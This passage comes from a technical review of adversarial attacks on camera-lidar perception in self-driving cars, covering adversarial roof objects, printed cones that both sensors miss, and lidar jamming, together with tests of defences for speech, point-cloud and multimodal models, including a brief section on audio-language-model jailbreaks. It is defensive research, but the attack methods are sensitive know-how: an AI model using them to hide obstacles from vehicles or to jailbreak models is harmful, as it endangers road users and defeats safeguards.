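measured from the centre of the image, with $f$ the focal length in pixels. The network then gives the point the image features from that pixel. A surface 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right appears at the same horizontal position as one 60 metres ahead and 6 metres to the right. If the match is off by a few pixels, a distant point can receive the features of a nearby object.

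A simple model shows how one corrupted input can dominate the result. Let $h_L$ and $h_C$ be the lidar and camera features, and let the detector report an object when

$$s = w_L \cdot h_L + w_C \cdot h_C > 0$$

A simple detector might add a score from each sensor and report an object when the total is positive. If the lidar contributes 4 and the camera 2, it reports the object. An attack that lowers the camera's score to −5 brings the total to −1, and the detector misses the object although the lidar data haven't changed. Real networks are more complicated, but the same can happen in them unless something limits each sensor's influence.

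In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) made a high-performance fusion detector miss objects and detect false ones by altering only the images, even though the detector also had lidar data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) likewise attacks fusion detectors through a single sensor.

Lidar can also be the weak point in a system that combines it with a camera. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023), false lidar points above the roofs of cars hid the cars from a fusion model. Hallyburton and colleagues also altered only the lidar data, placing false points where they would dominate the combined result. A single camera provides little direct evidence of distance, so false points along the line of sight to a real object can agree with the image.

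### One object on a vehicle's roof

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, looked for one object that would hide any car carrying it on its roof. They optimised its shape and colours together over all the vehicles in a dataset, making it a 3D counterpart of a universal perturbation. They used software to draw the object into recorded images and lidar scans, with the same position and shape in both, and didn't build a physical version.

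The group attacked MMF, a detector that projects image features onto lidar data, using KITTI and its own larger dataset, XENITH. To find out which input mattered, it sometimes optimised the object through only the image branch or only the lidar branch of the detector, while the object still appeared in both inputs. The table shows the percentage of previously detected vehicles that the detector missed under attack, and the percentage of attacks that caused any error, including a false vehicle elsewhere.

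| Detector and optimisation | KITTI, vehicle lost | KITTI, any error | XENITH, vehicle lost | XENITH, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only detector, optimised shape | 31.9% | 33.2% | 23.8% | 32.6% |
| Fusion, random object | 5.7% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Fusion, through the lidar branch | 8.0% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Fusion, through the camera branch | 26.1% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
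| Fusion, through both | 32.8% | 34.7% | 43.2% | 49.8% |

Most of the failure came from the camera branch. On XENITH, optimising the attack through the lidar branch as well added almost nothing. The results support both sides of the argument about fusion, because adding a camera made the detector much more resistant to an attack through lidar but also gave the attacker an easier input to exploit. Tu and colleagues conclude that images make the detector more vulnerable overall, which is clear on XENITH, but on KITTI the lidar-only detector did about as badly as the fusion detector.

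A vehicle counted as lost unless the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than 70% of their combined area, so some "lost" vehicles may have been reported in slightly the wrong place. The object could also be large. Each horizontal coordinate was limited to 0.8 metres, which allows a width of 1.6 metres if the coordinates start at the object's centre. However, random objects had little effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

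Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, also put a single object on car roofs in KITTI. They attacked a fusion model and a cascaded model, which uses each sensor's data separately. Each model missed the car more than half the time, and again the image contributed more to the failure than the lidar data did.

Tu and colleagues then trained MMF on attacked scenes and added layers that smooth out disturbances in the image features. On XENITH, this cut the attack's overall success rate from 49.8% to 10.8%, while precision on ordinary scenes fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. Compressing the images as JPEGs had practically no effect.

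The fix worked much better for lost vehicles, which fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, than for false ones, which fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. With a random object, the original detector's rates were 5.1% and 4.2%, so the attack lost its advantage over a random object only in hiding vehicles. Many of the false vehicles appeared far away, and Tu and colleagues trace them partly to mismatches between pixels and lidar points. A network's response to an object spreads beyond the object's outline, and a rotating lidar records its points over time, while the camera takes its picture in an instant. Training against one kind of object doesn't correct those mismatches, and the researchers warn that it may not protect against other attacks either.

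### An obstacle that neither sensor reports

Cao, Wang and colleagues wanted to hide an obstacle on the road itself. They chose its shape as the means of attack because a change of shape alters both the distances that a lidar measures and the light and shadow in a picture. In outline, they started from an ordinary shape $S$, such as a traffic cone, and looked for a slightly different shape $S'$:

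$$\min_{S'} \; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[c_C\big(R_C(t(S'))\big) + c_L\big(R_L(t(S'))\big)\Big] \qquad \text{such that} \qquad \|S'-S\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $R_C$ and $R_L$ simulate what the camera and the lidar record, $c_C$ and $c_L$ are the two networks' confidence that an object is present, and $t$ varies the object's position and angle. Another term keeps the surface smooth enough to print. If neither network detects the object, no rule for combining their detections can recover it.

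The lidar network tests whether each point lies in a cell, and this yes-or-no test blocks gradients, so the group replaced it with a smooth approximation. The rest of the attack uses projected gradient descent and averaging over viewpoints, both familiar from vision.

For the tests, software inserted the objects into 100 recorded street scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed an object they had detected in its original shape. The next table compares ways of changing a one-metre-high traffic cone.

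| Change to the cone | Average shift of a surface point | Neither network reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.4 cm | 8% |
| Search without gradients | 1.8 cm | 9% |
| Gradients, at most 0.5 cm per coordinate | 0.5 cm | 76% |
| Gradients, at most 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 93% |
| Gradients, at most 2 cm | 3.3 cm | 100% |

This is some of the best evidence that lidar networks, like image classifiers, are sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes. Larger changes worked more often, but random noise about the size of the largest changes seldom did, so size alone can't explain the success. The studies that deleted or scattered most of an object's points could not show this.

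The group tried four combinations of two lidar networks and two camera networks. Success rates were 100% for cones and benches and between 91% and 97% for a ride-on toy car. Toy cars made for one combination also worked on the others about 75% of the time. But each combination shares one network with two of the other three, so many of these tests only partly measured transfer.

There is less physical evidence. In a test with a lidar on a real vehicle, Apollo's lidar network detected a plain 75-centimetre box in 84 of 99 frames and a 3D-printed adversarial version in 1 of 108. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle and continued with a small printed cone on a model road, using a real lidar and a phone camera. The lidar and camera networks both missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 when the software used a different lidar network from the one the cone was made for. An ordinary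 cone also went undetected at one position with the original lidar network and at four with the other. Nobody drove a full-size vehicle with both sensors towards a printed cone.

A later paper, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extends the attack to systems that also use radar. Newer detectors also use earlier frames, so *AdvMTO* (2026) generates camera and lidar observations of one object over time.

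### Altering some inputs or all of them

*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors that build a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. BEVDet uses one set of camera images at a time, BEVDet4D adds features from the previous set, and DAL combines camera images with lidar. These three use convolutional networks. BEVFormer uses a transformer and keeps a memory of earlier frames.

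All the data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The group put adversarial patches on objects in the camera images and attached adversarial shapes to vehicles and pedestrians in the lidar data. The two attacks used separate objects rather than a single one that misleads both sensors. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

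| Detector | Altered input | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet | Camera images | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D | Latest camera images only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D | All camera images | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL | All camera images | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL | All camera images and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVFormer | None | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BEVFormer | Attack prepared on BEVDet4D | 0.07 | 0.03 |

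Yang and colleagues conclude that an attack succeeds completely when it alters every input, and that a detector can still find objects using unaltered inputs. The BEVDet4D results directly support this. For DAL, the table gives no score without an attack, so it doesn't show how much harm the altered images did alone. The group also didn't test altered lidar data alone. If altering only the lidar data had also reduced the score to zero, the attacker would not have needed to alter the images.

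The attack on BEVFormer lowered its score for cars by 71% and for pedestrians by 77%, a large effect given that the surrogate had a different architecture. But a patch also covers part of the object, which could itself lower the score, and the group didn't report a comparison with plain patches of the same size. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. Its results table lists an attack on camera and lidar, although BEVDet4D takes no lidar data, and its abstract reports transfer from DAL to a fifth detector, BEVFusion, for which the paper gives no result. The detectors also scored poorly on the simulated scenes without an attack.

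Fusion also depends on timing. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe DejaVu, an attack that uses a vehicle's internal network to delay some sensor data so that camera and lidar no longer match. Each sensor's data remain genuine, and the error arises only when the software combines them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed, in a single scene, that a one-second lidar delay made BEVFusion miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Earlier studies usually considered delays of under half a second.

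### From a sensor error to a driving error

A detector's mistake in one frame rarely affects steering or braking directly. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced each attack's effects through the software that tracks objects, predicts how they will move and plans the vehicle's movement. They relied on published results and expert judgement, so the review shows where an attack is likely to fail but not how often. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, only four had been tested on systems with sensor fusion.

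Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next and tolerates short gaps. To hide a car that the vehicle has already detected, an attack therefore has to work for many frames in a row. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each frame, independently, it succeeds in $k$ consecutive frames with probability $p^k$. At ten frames per second, an attack with a 90% success rate per frame has a 35% chance of working for a full second, and one with a 50% rate has about a 0.1% chance.

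Failures in successive frames are rarely independent, though, because the same object stays in view. Both networks missed the adversarial cone about 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres. A vehicle at 25 miles per hour takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames, to get from 35 to 7 metres. If failures were independent, the networks would miss the cone in all 25 frames only 28% of the time. But in a driving simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Probably either the misses clustered, or the detections were too few or too late for the vehicle to stop.

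The same tolerance can help an attacker who creates a false object, because once the tracker has accepted the object, it may keep tracking it through frames in which the spoofing fails. Changing an object's apparent type can also disrupt tracking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a detected car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracker dropped the car's history and started again, leaving the prediction software with too little data to forecast the car's movement. They edited the label themselves, so a real attack would still have to produce that error.

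Prediction can make a small error larger. If a false object drifts 1 metre towards the vehicle's lane in half a second, the software may estimate its speed at 2 metres per second and predict that it will move another 6 metres in the next three seconds. This matters for lidar spoofing because a convincing false object is hard to create less than 5 metres away. A moving false object at medium range may be enough to make the vehicle brake, since the planner responds to the object's predicted position.

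Other parts of the software can stop an error. Lou and colleagues disturbed the lidar detection of a parked car so that a prediction network expected it to move, which caused unnecessary braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would not predict movement for a stationary object. Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and it uses the vulnerable prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. A researcher who connects a detector directly to a prediction network leaves out these safeguards.

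Whether the remaining error is dangerous depends on the scene. Missing a stop sign matters at a busy junction and may have no consequence at an empty one. Distance matters even more. With speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

so twice the speed requires four times the distance. The 7 metres at which Cao, Wang and colleagues placed their objects correspond to 25 miles per hour and a deceleration of 8.9 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. This leaves no time for the software to react, so a vehicle would have to detect the object somewhat earlier.

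A separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound might still prevent the crash. Cao, Wang and colleagues doubt that it always would, citing a test in which such systems in popular cars failed to avoid 60% of crashes. Even a successful emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, as can braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

Yang and colleagues simulated a collision, but with a very simple planner. Their vehicle accelerated to 16 metres per second unless it detected an obstacle within 20 metres, in which case it matched the obstacle's speed. When the attack hid a car ahead travelling at 8 metres per second, the vehicle ran into it. Because the vehicle had no tracking and no emergency brake, a long enough run of missed detections was bound to cause a collision, so the test adds little to the detection scores.

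### What simulators and open software can show about products

A simulator lets researchers run the same scene with and without an attack, so they can attribute a crash to the attack rather than to a difficult road. They can also repeat the test many times without risk. In open-source software such as Apollo, they can see which component failed. Simulator tests can therefore provide good evidence that a particular design has a weakness.

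Tests in a simulator are weaker evidence of the danger on a road, because the simulator may leave out sensor noise, dirt, unusual light or the reflections of a real surface. It may also give the attacker unrealistic control over what the sensors record. Apollo and Autoware can run on real vehicles, and Apollo was in use in a self-driving taxi service in China when Cao, Wang and colleagues tested it. Still, they studied particular versions of its networks, and a later version or a competitor's system may behave differently. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) examined lidar attacks on a newer version of Autoware in a simulator, and say in *Poster* that researchers have not thoroughly validated fusion in practical driving systems.

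Commercial systems are harder to study because companies keep their software closed. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) write in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that this is an obstacle to designing and testing defences. Attackers face the same obstacle, but Cao, Wang and colleagues note that others have reverse-engineered parts of Tesla's Autopilot, and that an attacker could buy or rent a vehicle to do the same.

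Researchers have tested attacks on single types of sensor in finished products. A projected pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and commercial voice assistants accepted commands sent by ultrasound or laser. But the camera-lidar experiments described here used recorded data, simulators, a model road or a research vehicle, not a commercial self-driving car. All of these were demonstrations by researchers, so they can't show how often anyone has used such attacks maliciously.

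Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded newer designs in which a single network or a foundation model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a vehicle has no separate tracking and prediction, so it may lack some of the steps that filter out errors in Apollo. Its developers also can't inspect a list of detected objects to find where an attack took effect.

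## Tests of whether defences carry over

Vision researchers defend models mainly by training them on attacked inputs, cleaning inputs before the model receives them, or proving that no change below a certain size can alter the output. Researchers have since tried these methods on speech, point clouds and multimodal encoders.

The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Many defences look strong when the attacker prepares inputs for the undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If $p$ is a cleaning step in front of the model, the adaptive attacker includes it in the optimisation:

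$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(\theta,\; p(x+\delta),\; y\big)$$

Adversarial training has no separate step to include, so a white-box attack on the retrained model is already adaptive.

### Adversarial training on speech

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a speech recogniser on attacks generated both with and without supervision. Under white-box attack, the recogniser's word error rate was 4.1% better than that of the best earlier defence. They also tested attacks transferred from other models. The gain is relative to other defended recognisers, so you can't work out from it how many words the system still gets wrong.

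Robustness in speech recognition also needs two measures. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) combines adversarial training with a denoiser and assumes an attacker who knows both. It counts word errors against both the correct transcript and the attacker's intended sentence. A defence can stop the system from producing the attacker's sentence but still leave many errors in the transcript, as MP3 compression did in Schönherr and colleagues' tests.

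Training on noisy or sped-up speech, without any attacks, takes less computation. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested this with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. For most recognisers, the attack succeeded slightly less often or needed a more audible perturbation. The benefit was clearest for recognisers that write the transcript piece by piece. Accuracy on ordinary speech was not clearly related to resistance to the attack. This fits the results for Whisper, whose varied training data helped far more against random noise than against deliberate changes.

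Adversarial training caused little or no loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs in the stereo depth networks of Wong and colleagues and the camera-lidar detector of Tu and colleagues. The method therefore works outside image classification, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

### A small trained head on a frozen encoder

Retraining a large multimodal encoder is expensive and may disturb the alignment between its modalities. Liao and colleagues left UniBind's encoders unchanged and put a small network, called a head, behind each one. They first trained the head $h_m$ to reproduce the encoder's vectors $\phi_m(x)$ on ordinary inputs by minimising

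$$\big\|h_m(\phi_m(x)) - \phi_m(x)\big\|_2^2$$

They then trained it on attacked inputs and compared several losses. The cross-entropy loss, which they considered the best compromise, trains the head to move an attacked input closer to its correct class than to the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Clean, original encoder | Clean, with head | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
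|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageNet | 82.9 | 63.8 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Video, MSR-VTT | 34.7 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Point clouds, ModelNet40 | 71.8 | 31.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Thermal images, LLVIP | 72.9 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Sound, ESC-50 | 70.6 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

The head seems to have made UniBind twice as accurate on attacked point clouds as on clean ones. That can't be its real robustness. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error:

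$$\text{acc}(\varepsilon) = P\big(\hat y(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big)$$

True accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may always choose $\delta = 0$. It also can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. UniBind's true accuracy under attack on point clouds is therefore at most 31.0%, and it could be zero.

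The likely explanation is that the attacks were not aimed at the defended model. The paper describes AutoAttack as a test of the frozen classifier and says that the group generated its training pairs offline. It does not say that the group recomputed the test attacks against the new head. If the group had run the standard attack on the encoder and head together, every input the model already misclassified would have counted as a successful attack, so accuracy under attack could not have exceeded clean accuracy.

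The thermal results suggest that the head may instead have learned to recognise an attacked image and reverse the encoder's answer. That benchmark has only two classes, so a successful attack always produces the other one. Without the head, UniBind's accuracy under attack was 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% at the three budgets. Reversing its answers would give 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%, close to what the head achieved. The head could do something similar with more classes, because an untargeted attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the input, and the perturbation can then reveal that label. The group trained the head only on attacks at 8/255, which would explain why accuracy on point clouds, thermal images and sound was highest at that budget.

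Another problem with the sound results is that the group trained on the full ESC-50 dataset, which may include the test recordings. For the other benchmarks, the training set was five times the size of the test set. On ImageNet, accuracy fell under attack as expected, and the head raised it only from 0.3% to 4.7% at the largest budget.

Liao and colleagues also tried a version that uses low-rank adaptation to train far fewer values in the head. Its accuracy was 70.5% on clean sound but only 2.3% under attack at 8/255. Either version would be simple to test properly, since the head is an ordinary network and gradients pass through it. Until someone does so, the experiment is not reliable evidence that calibration protects non-visual inputs.

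### Compression and other cleaning

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and many adversarial perturbations consist of such detail. Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their illusions, images altered to match a chosen text, before giving them to the encoder. They then made new illusions by optimising through a differentiable approximation of JPEG. They limited the changes to 16/255. The table shows how often the encoder chose the attacker's label.

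| Illusion | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not compressed | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, compressed | 5% | 27% |
| Prepared for JPEG, not compressed | 72% | 98% |
| Prepared for JPEG, compressed | 88% | 94% |

Testing only ordinary illusions would have made compression look like an almost complete defence for ImageBind. Compression still weakened the attack, as the average similarity to the target text was 0.77 for ordinary illusions before compression and 0.40 for adaptive illusions after it. The compressed adaptive illusions were still closer to their target text than genuine photographs are to their labels, which is enough to mislead a classifier but may not be enough to control an image generator reliably.

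The group also considered detecting illusions instead of cleaning them. A detector can compare an image's vector with the vectors of slightly changed copies, such as blurred or flipped ones. For ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images, 0.37 for ordinary illusions and 0.78 for adaptive illusions, which were made to survive JPEG compression. The group concludes that the adaptive attack defeats this defence too, but its figures don't clearly show this. With JPEG copies alone, ordinary images averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and adaptive illusions averaged 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.80 would catch about four fifths of the adaptive illusions and wrongly flag 2 or 3% of ordinary images. But the attacker had optimised only against compression, and might do better by also optimising against the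 detector.

All of these compression tests used images. The closest equivalent for speech is Carlini and Wagner's MP3 experiment, which showed the same pattern. Compression forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation but didn't prevent the attack.

A vocoder cleans speech more thoroughly, because it generates a new waveform from a description of the old one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested one with DeepSpeech and a newer transformer recogniser. Even when the attack targeted the vocoder and the recogniser together, the transcript remained far from the attacker's sentence, though this doesn't mean the recogniser transcribed the original words correctly. The vocoder did better than JPEG, but the attacker also had the harder task of forcing a whole sentence instead of one label.

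### Cleaning point clouds

*DUP-Net* (2018) defends a classifier of 3D objects in two steps. It removes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, then uses a network to fill in a denser surface. The defence lowered accuracy on clean objects by about 2 percentage points. With it, accuracy was 87.6% against attacks that added clusters of points and 68.4% against attacks that added small objects. A simpler defence, which deletes points at random, did better, with 92.0% and 92.4% respectively. Against attacks that deleted points, removing outliers slightly reduced accuracy because it took away more of an already incomplete shape.

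In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), an attack that took DUP-Net into account succeeded every time, although the DUP-Net paper says the defence is difficult to attack a second time because it is not differentiable. The outlier filter either deletes a point or leaves it where it is, so an attacker can follow the gradient for the points that remain. The network that fills in the surface is also differentiable.

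The later paper compares DUP-Net with ME-Net, an image defence that adaptive attacks had also broken, and concludes that defences of this type offer no true robustness for point clouds either. As in vision, blocking the attacker's gradient did not make the classifier robust.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against adaptive attacks too. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of copies that receive the winning class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the perturbation's length $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

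$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If 90% of the copies agree and the rest all go to one other class, $R$ is $1.28\,\sigma$.

This length is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the guarantee weakens when an attacker spreads the perturbation over many values. If it is spread evenly over $n$ values, each can change by only $R/\sqrt{n}$. For one second of sound at 16 kHz, that is about 1% of $\sigma$, or 40 dB below the added noise, and for ten seconds it is 50 dB below.

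Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper with perturbations 40 dB below the speech. To guarantee protection against them in a one-second recording at this level of agreement, the defender would have to add noise as loud as the speech. With that much noise, even the largest Whisper model gets about a third of the words wrong. If 99.9% of the copies agreed, the noise could be about 8 dB quieter.

Smoothing often helps against attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) applied it to systems that identify who is speaking. The guarantee covers only attacks that limit the perturbation's length, but the defence also performed well against attacks that limit the change to each value. The underlying classifier had an advantage because its developers had trained it on speech with real noise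 and echoes.

This method suits a speaker recogniser well because it chooses one label, but it doesn't suit a speech recogniser, whose transcripts of the noisy copies may all differ slightly. If a speech recogniser has an independent 90% chance of getting each word right, only about 35% of its transcripts of a ten-word sentence will be completely correct.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns this into a yes-or-no question by setting a limit on the word error rate. In the same example, 93% of the copies have at most two wrong words, which gives $R = 1.47\,\sigma$. Most of the copies will still have at most two wrong words after any perturbation shorter than $R$. This guarantee is weaker than the one for an image label.

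*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that the certificate applies to the space where the defender adds the noise. Noise on the waveform limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the waveform. Noise on a spectrogram certifies a distance between spectrograms, but a small change to the waveform can cause a large change in the spectrogram, especially in quiet passages if the spectrogram is logarithmic. For point clouds, noise on the coordinates would certify against small shifts but not against adding or deleting points, which would change the number of values.

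Multimodal encoders are harder to certify than classifiers because they output a vector for unknown later uses rather than a class. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also argue that no pixel budget separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. They show that changes of the same size can either leave a picture recognisable or turn it into a different picture, which should have a different vector. They expect adversarial training to make such encoders considerably less accurate, but didn't test this.

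### Defences for audio models

Some defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests, work inside the audio-language model instead of on the sound. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes two that don't require retraining. Activation steering pushes the model's internal vectors in a direction associated with refusal, and activation patching replaces or switches off the internal values most sensitive to the attack. Other methods change the recording, either by adding random noise or by adding a signal, in selected frequency bands, that activates the model's own safety features.

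*SPIRIT* (2025) tested patching on Qwen2-Audio, the model that Ziv and colleagues later attacked through its encoder. Patching worked better than switching values off or adding a constant to them. In the language model, changing 5% of the values blocked a high proportion of attacks without reducing quality. Patching also helped in the audio encoder, but the usefulness score fell from 6.77 to 6.41 when the defence changed 10% of the values, and to 6.33 at 20%. *SoundBreak* also describes a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A patched model still has gradients, so the most informative test is an attack optimised against the patched model.

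Attacks transfer poorly between speech recognisers, which allows a defence that would be less promising for images. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, ran several recognisers on each recording. They converted the transcripts to a phonetic form, so that different spellings of the same sound would match, and measured how similar the transcripts were. A classifier then flagged recordings on which the recognisers disagreed too much, with an accuracy of 99.88%.

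An adaptive attacker has to make all the recognisers produce similar text. Zeng and colleagues anticipated this and also trained their detector on made-up similarity scores that simulate an attack fooling some of the recognisers but not all. The defence depends on the recognisers being different from each other. Olivier and colleagues have since shown that an attack on one recogniser with self-supervised pretraining can make others like it output much of the attacker's chosen sentence, so a detector built only from such models would be a poor choice. The defence also wouldn't stop commands sent by ultrasound or laser, because every recogniser would transcribe them correctly.

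### Marking the lidar's own pulses

Lidar manufacturers can defend the measurement itself. Some vary the timing of the pulses, a technique originally meant to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Others use fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs, changes the interval between them at random and accepts only echoes with the expected interval.

Instead of guessing the interval, an attacker can send a dense stream of false pulses, in which some pairs will have nearly the right spacing by chance. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) cites an adaptive attack by Sato and colleagues that defeated fingerprinted lidars at high speed and long distance. Fingerprinting worked against ordinary interference but, like DUP-Net, failed once an attacker took it into account.

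The chip that Nonaka and colleagues presented in October 2026 also varies the strength of the pulses. For each shot $k$, the lidar chooses an interval $\Delta t_k$ and a ratio $r_k$ between the strengths of the two pulses. It accepts a pair with measured values $\Delta\hat t$ and $\hat r$ only if

$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\hat r - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same surface, so they lose the same share of their strength and the ratio survives. A false pair with the right spacing will usually have the wrong ratio. This works only if the receiver isn't saturated, because otherwise it can't measure the strengths correctly.

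In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack destroyed every measurement when the lidar ran without the new check. With the check, the lidar kept 73% of the point cloud, and the pedestrian was visible again. When there was no attack, the lidar measured correctly every time, with or without the check.

The group did not run the complete defence in real time. They scanned the scene twice under attack, at a different laser strength each time, then applied the check to the recorded data. They tested one known attack and did not adapt it to the new fingerprint. An attacker who also varied the strength of the false pulses would sometimes match both values by chance, and the experiment doesn't show how often. According to the paper, stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a further defence.

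### Recovering the lost echo

In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues described a neural network for recovering real echoes from the full waveform. It works best when it can compare measurements that several receivers take at the same moment. On simulated data based on nuScenes, the network placed 68% of the attacked points within half a metre of their true position with one receiver at a time, and 86% with five. Using more than five receivers hardly improved this. Without the defence, about 3% of the attacked points were within half a metre.

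Object detectors worked on the recovered point clouds, though not always as well as on the originals. On the same data, jamming reduced the precision of PointPillars from 69.9% to zero, and reconstruction brought it back to between 64% and 66%. Another detector, CenterPoint, recovered from zero to about 59%, compared with 72.7% without an attack. In real static scenes, the detectors did as well after reconstruction as they did without an attack, or slightly better.

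The group made the defence harder to evade by randomly varying the timing of the attack pulses in its training data, so the network couldn't rely on a regular rhythm. But the network is itself a learned model, so a fair adaptive test would let an attacker choose the pulses so that the network mistakes them for echoes.

### Why vision defences cannot replace them

Adversarial training, cleaning and smoothing all rely on the input still containing enough information to find the correct answer. Jamming removes that information from a point cloud by making its distances practically random. A detector trained on jammed scans could learn where pedestrians usually stand, but no calculation on those points can recover an actual pedestrian's position. Jamming can also move points by many metres, far beyond any useful distance that smoothing can certify.

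Yoshida and colleagues tried two standard filters on jammed scans, including the outlier filter that DUP-Net uses. Both removed some noise, but neither restored any object. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as another sensor or the raw light signal. Software can still detect an attack, and a vehicle may then rely on its cameras or on earlier scans.

The lidar defences don't help against an object whose shape misleads the detector. The adversarial traffic cone of Cao, Wang and colleagues reflects the lidar's own pulses with the correct interval and ratio, so the chip would accept every echo. Waveform reconstruction would also preserve the cone's points, because they are genuine. The sensor measures the surface correctly but the network misinterprets it, so protection has to come from a more robust detector or from another sensor that the shape doesn't fool.
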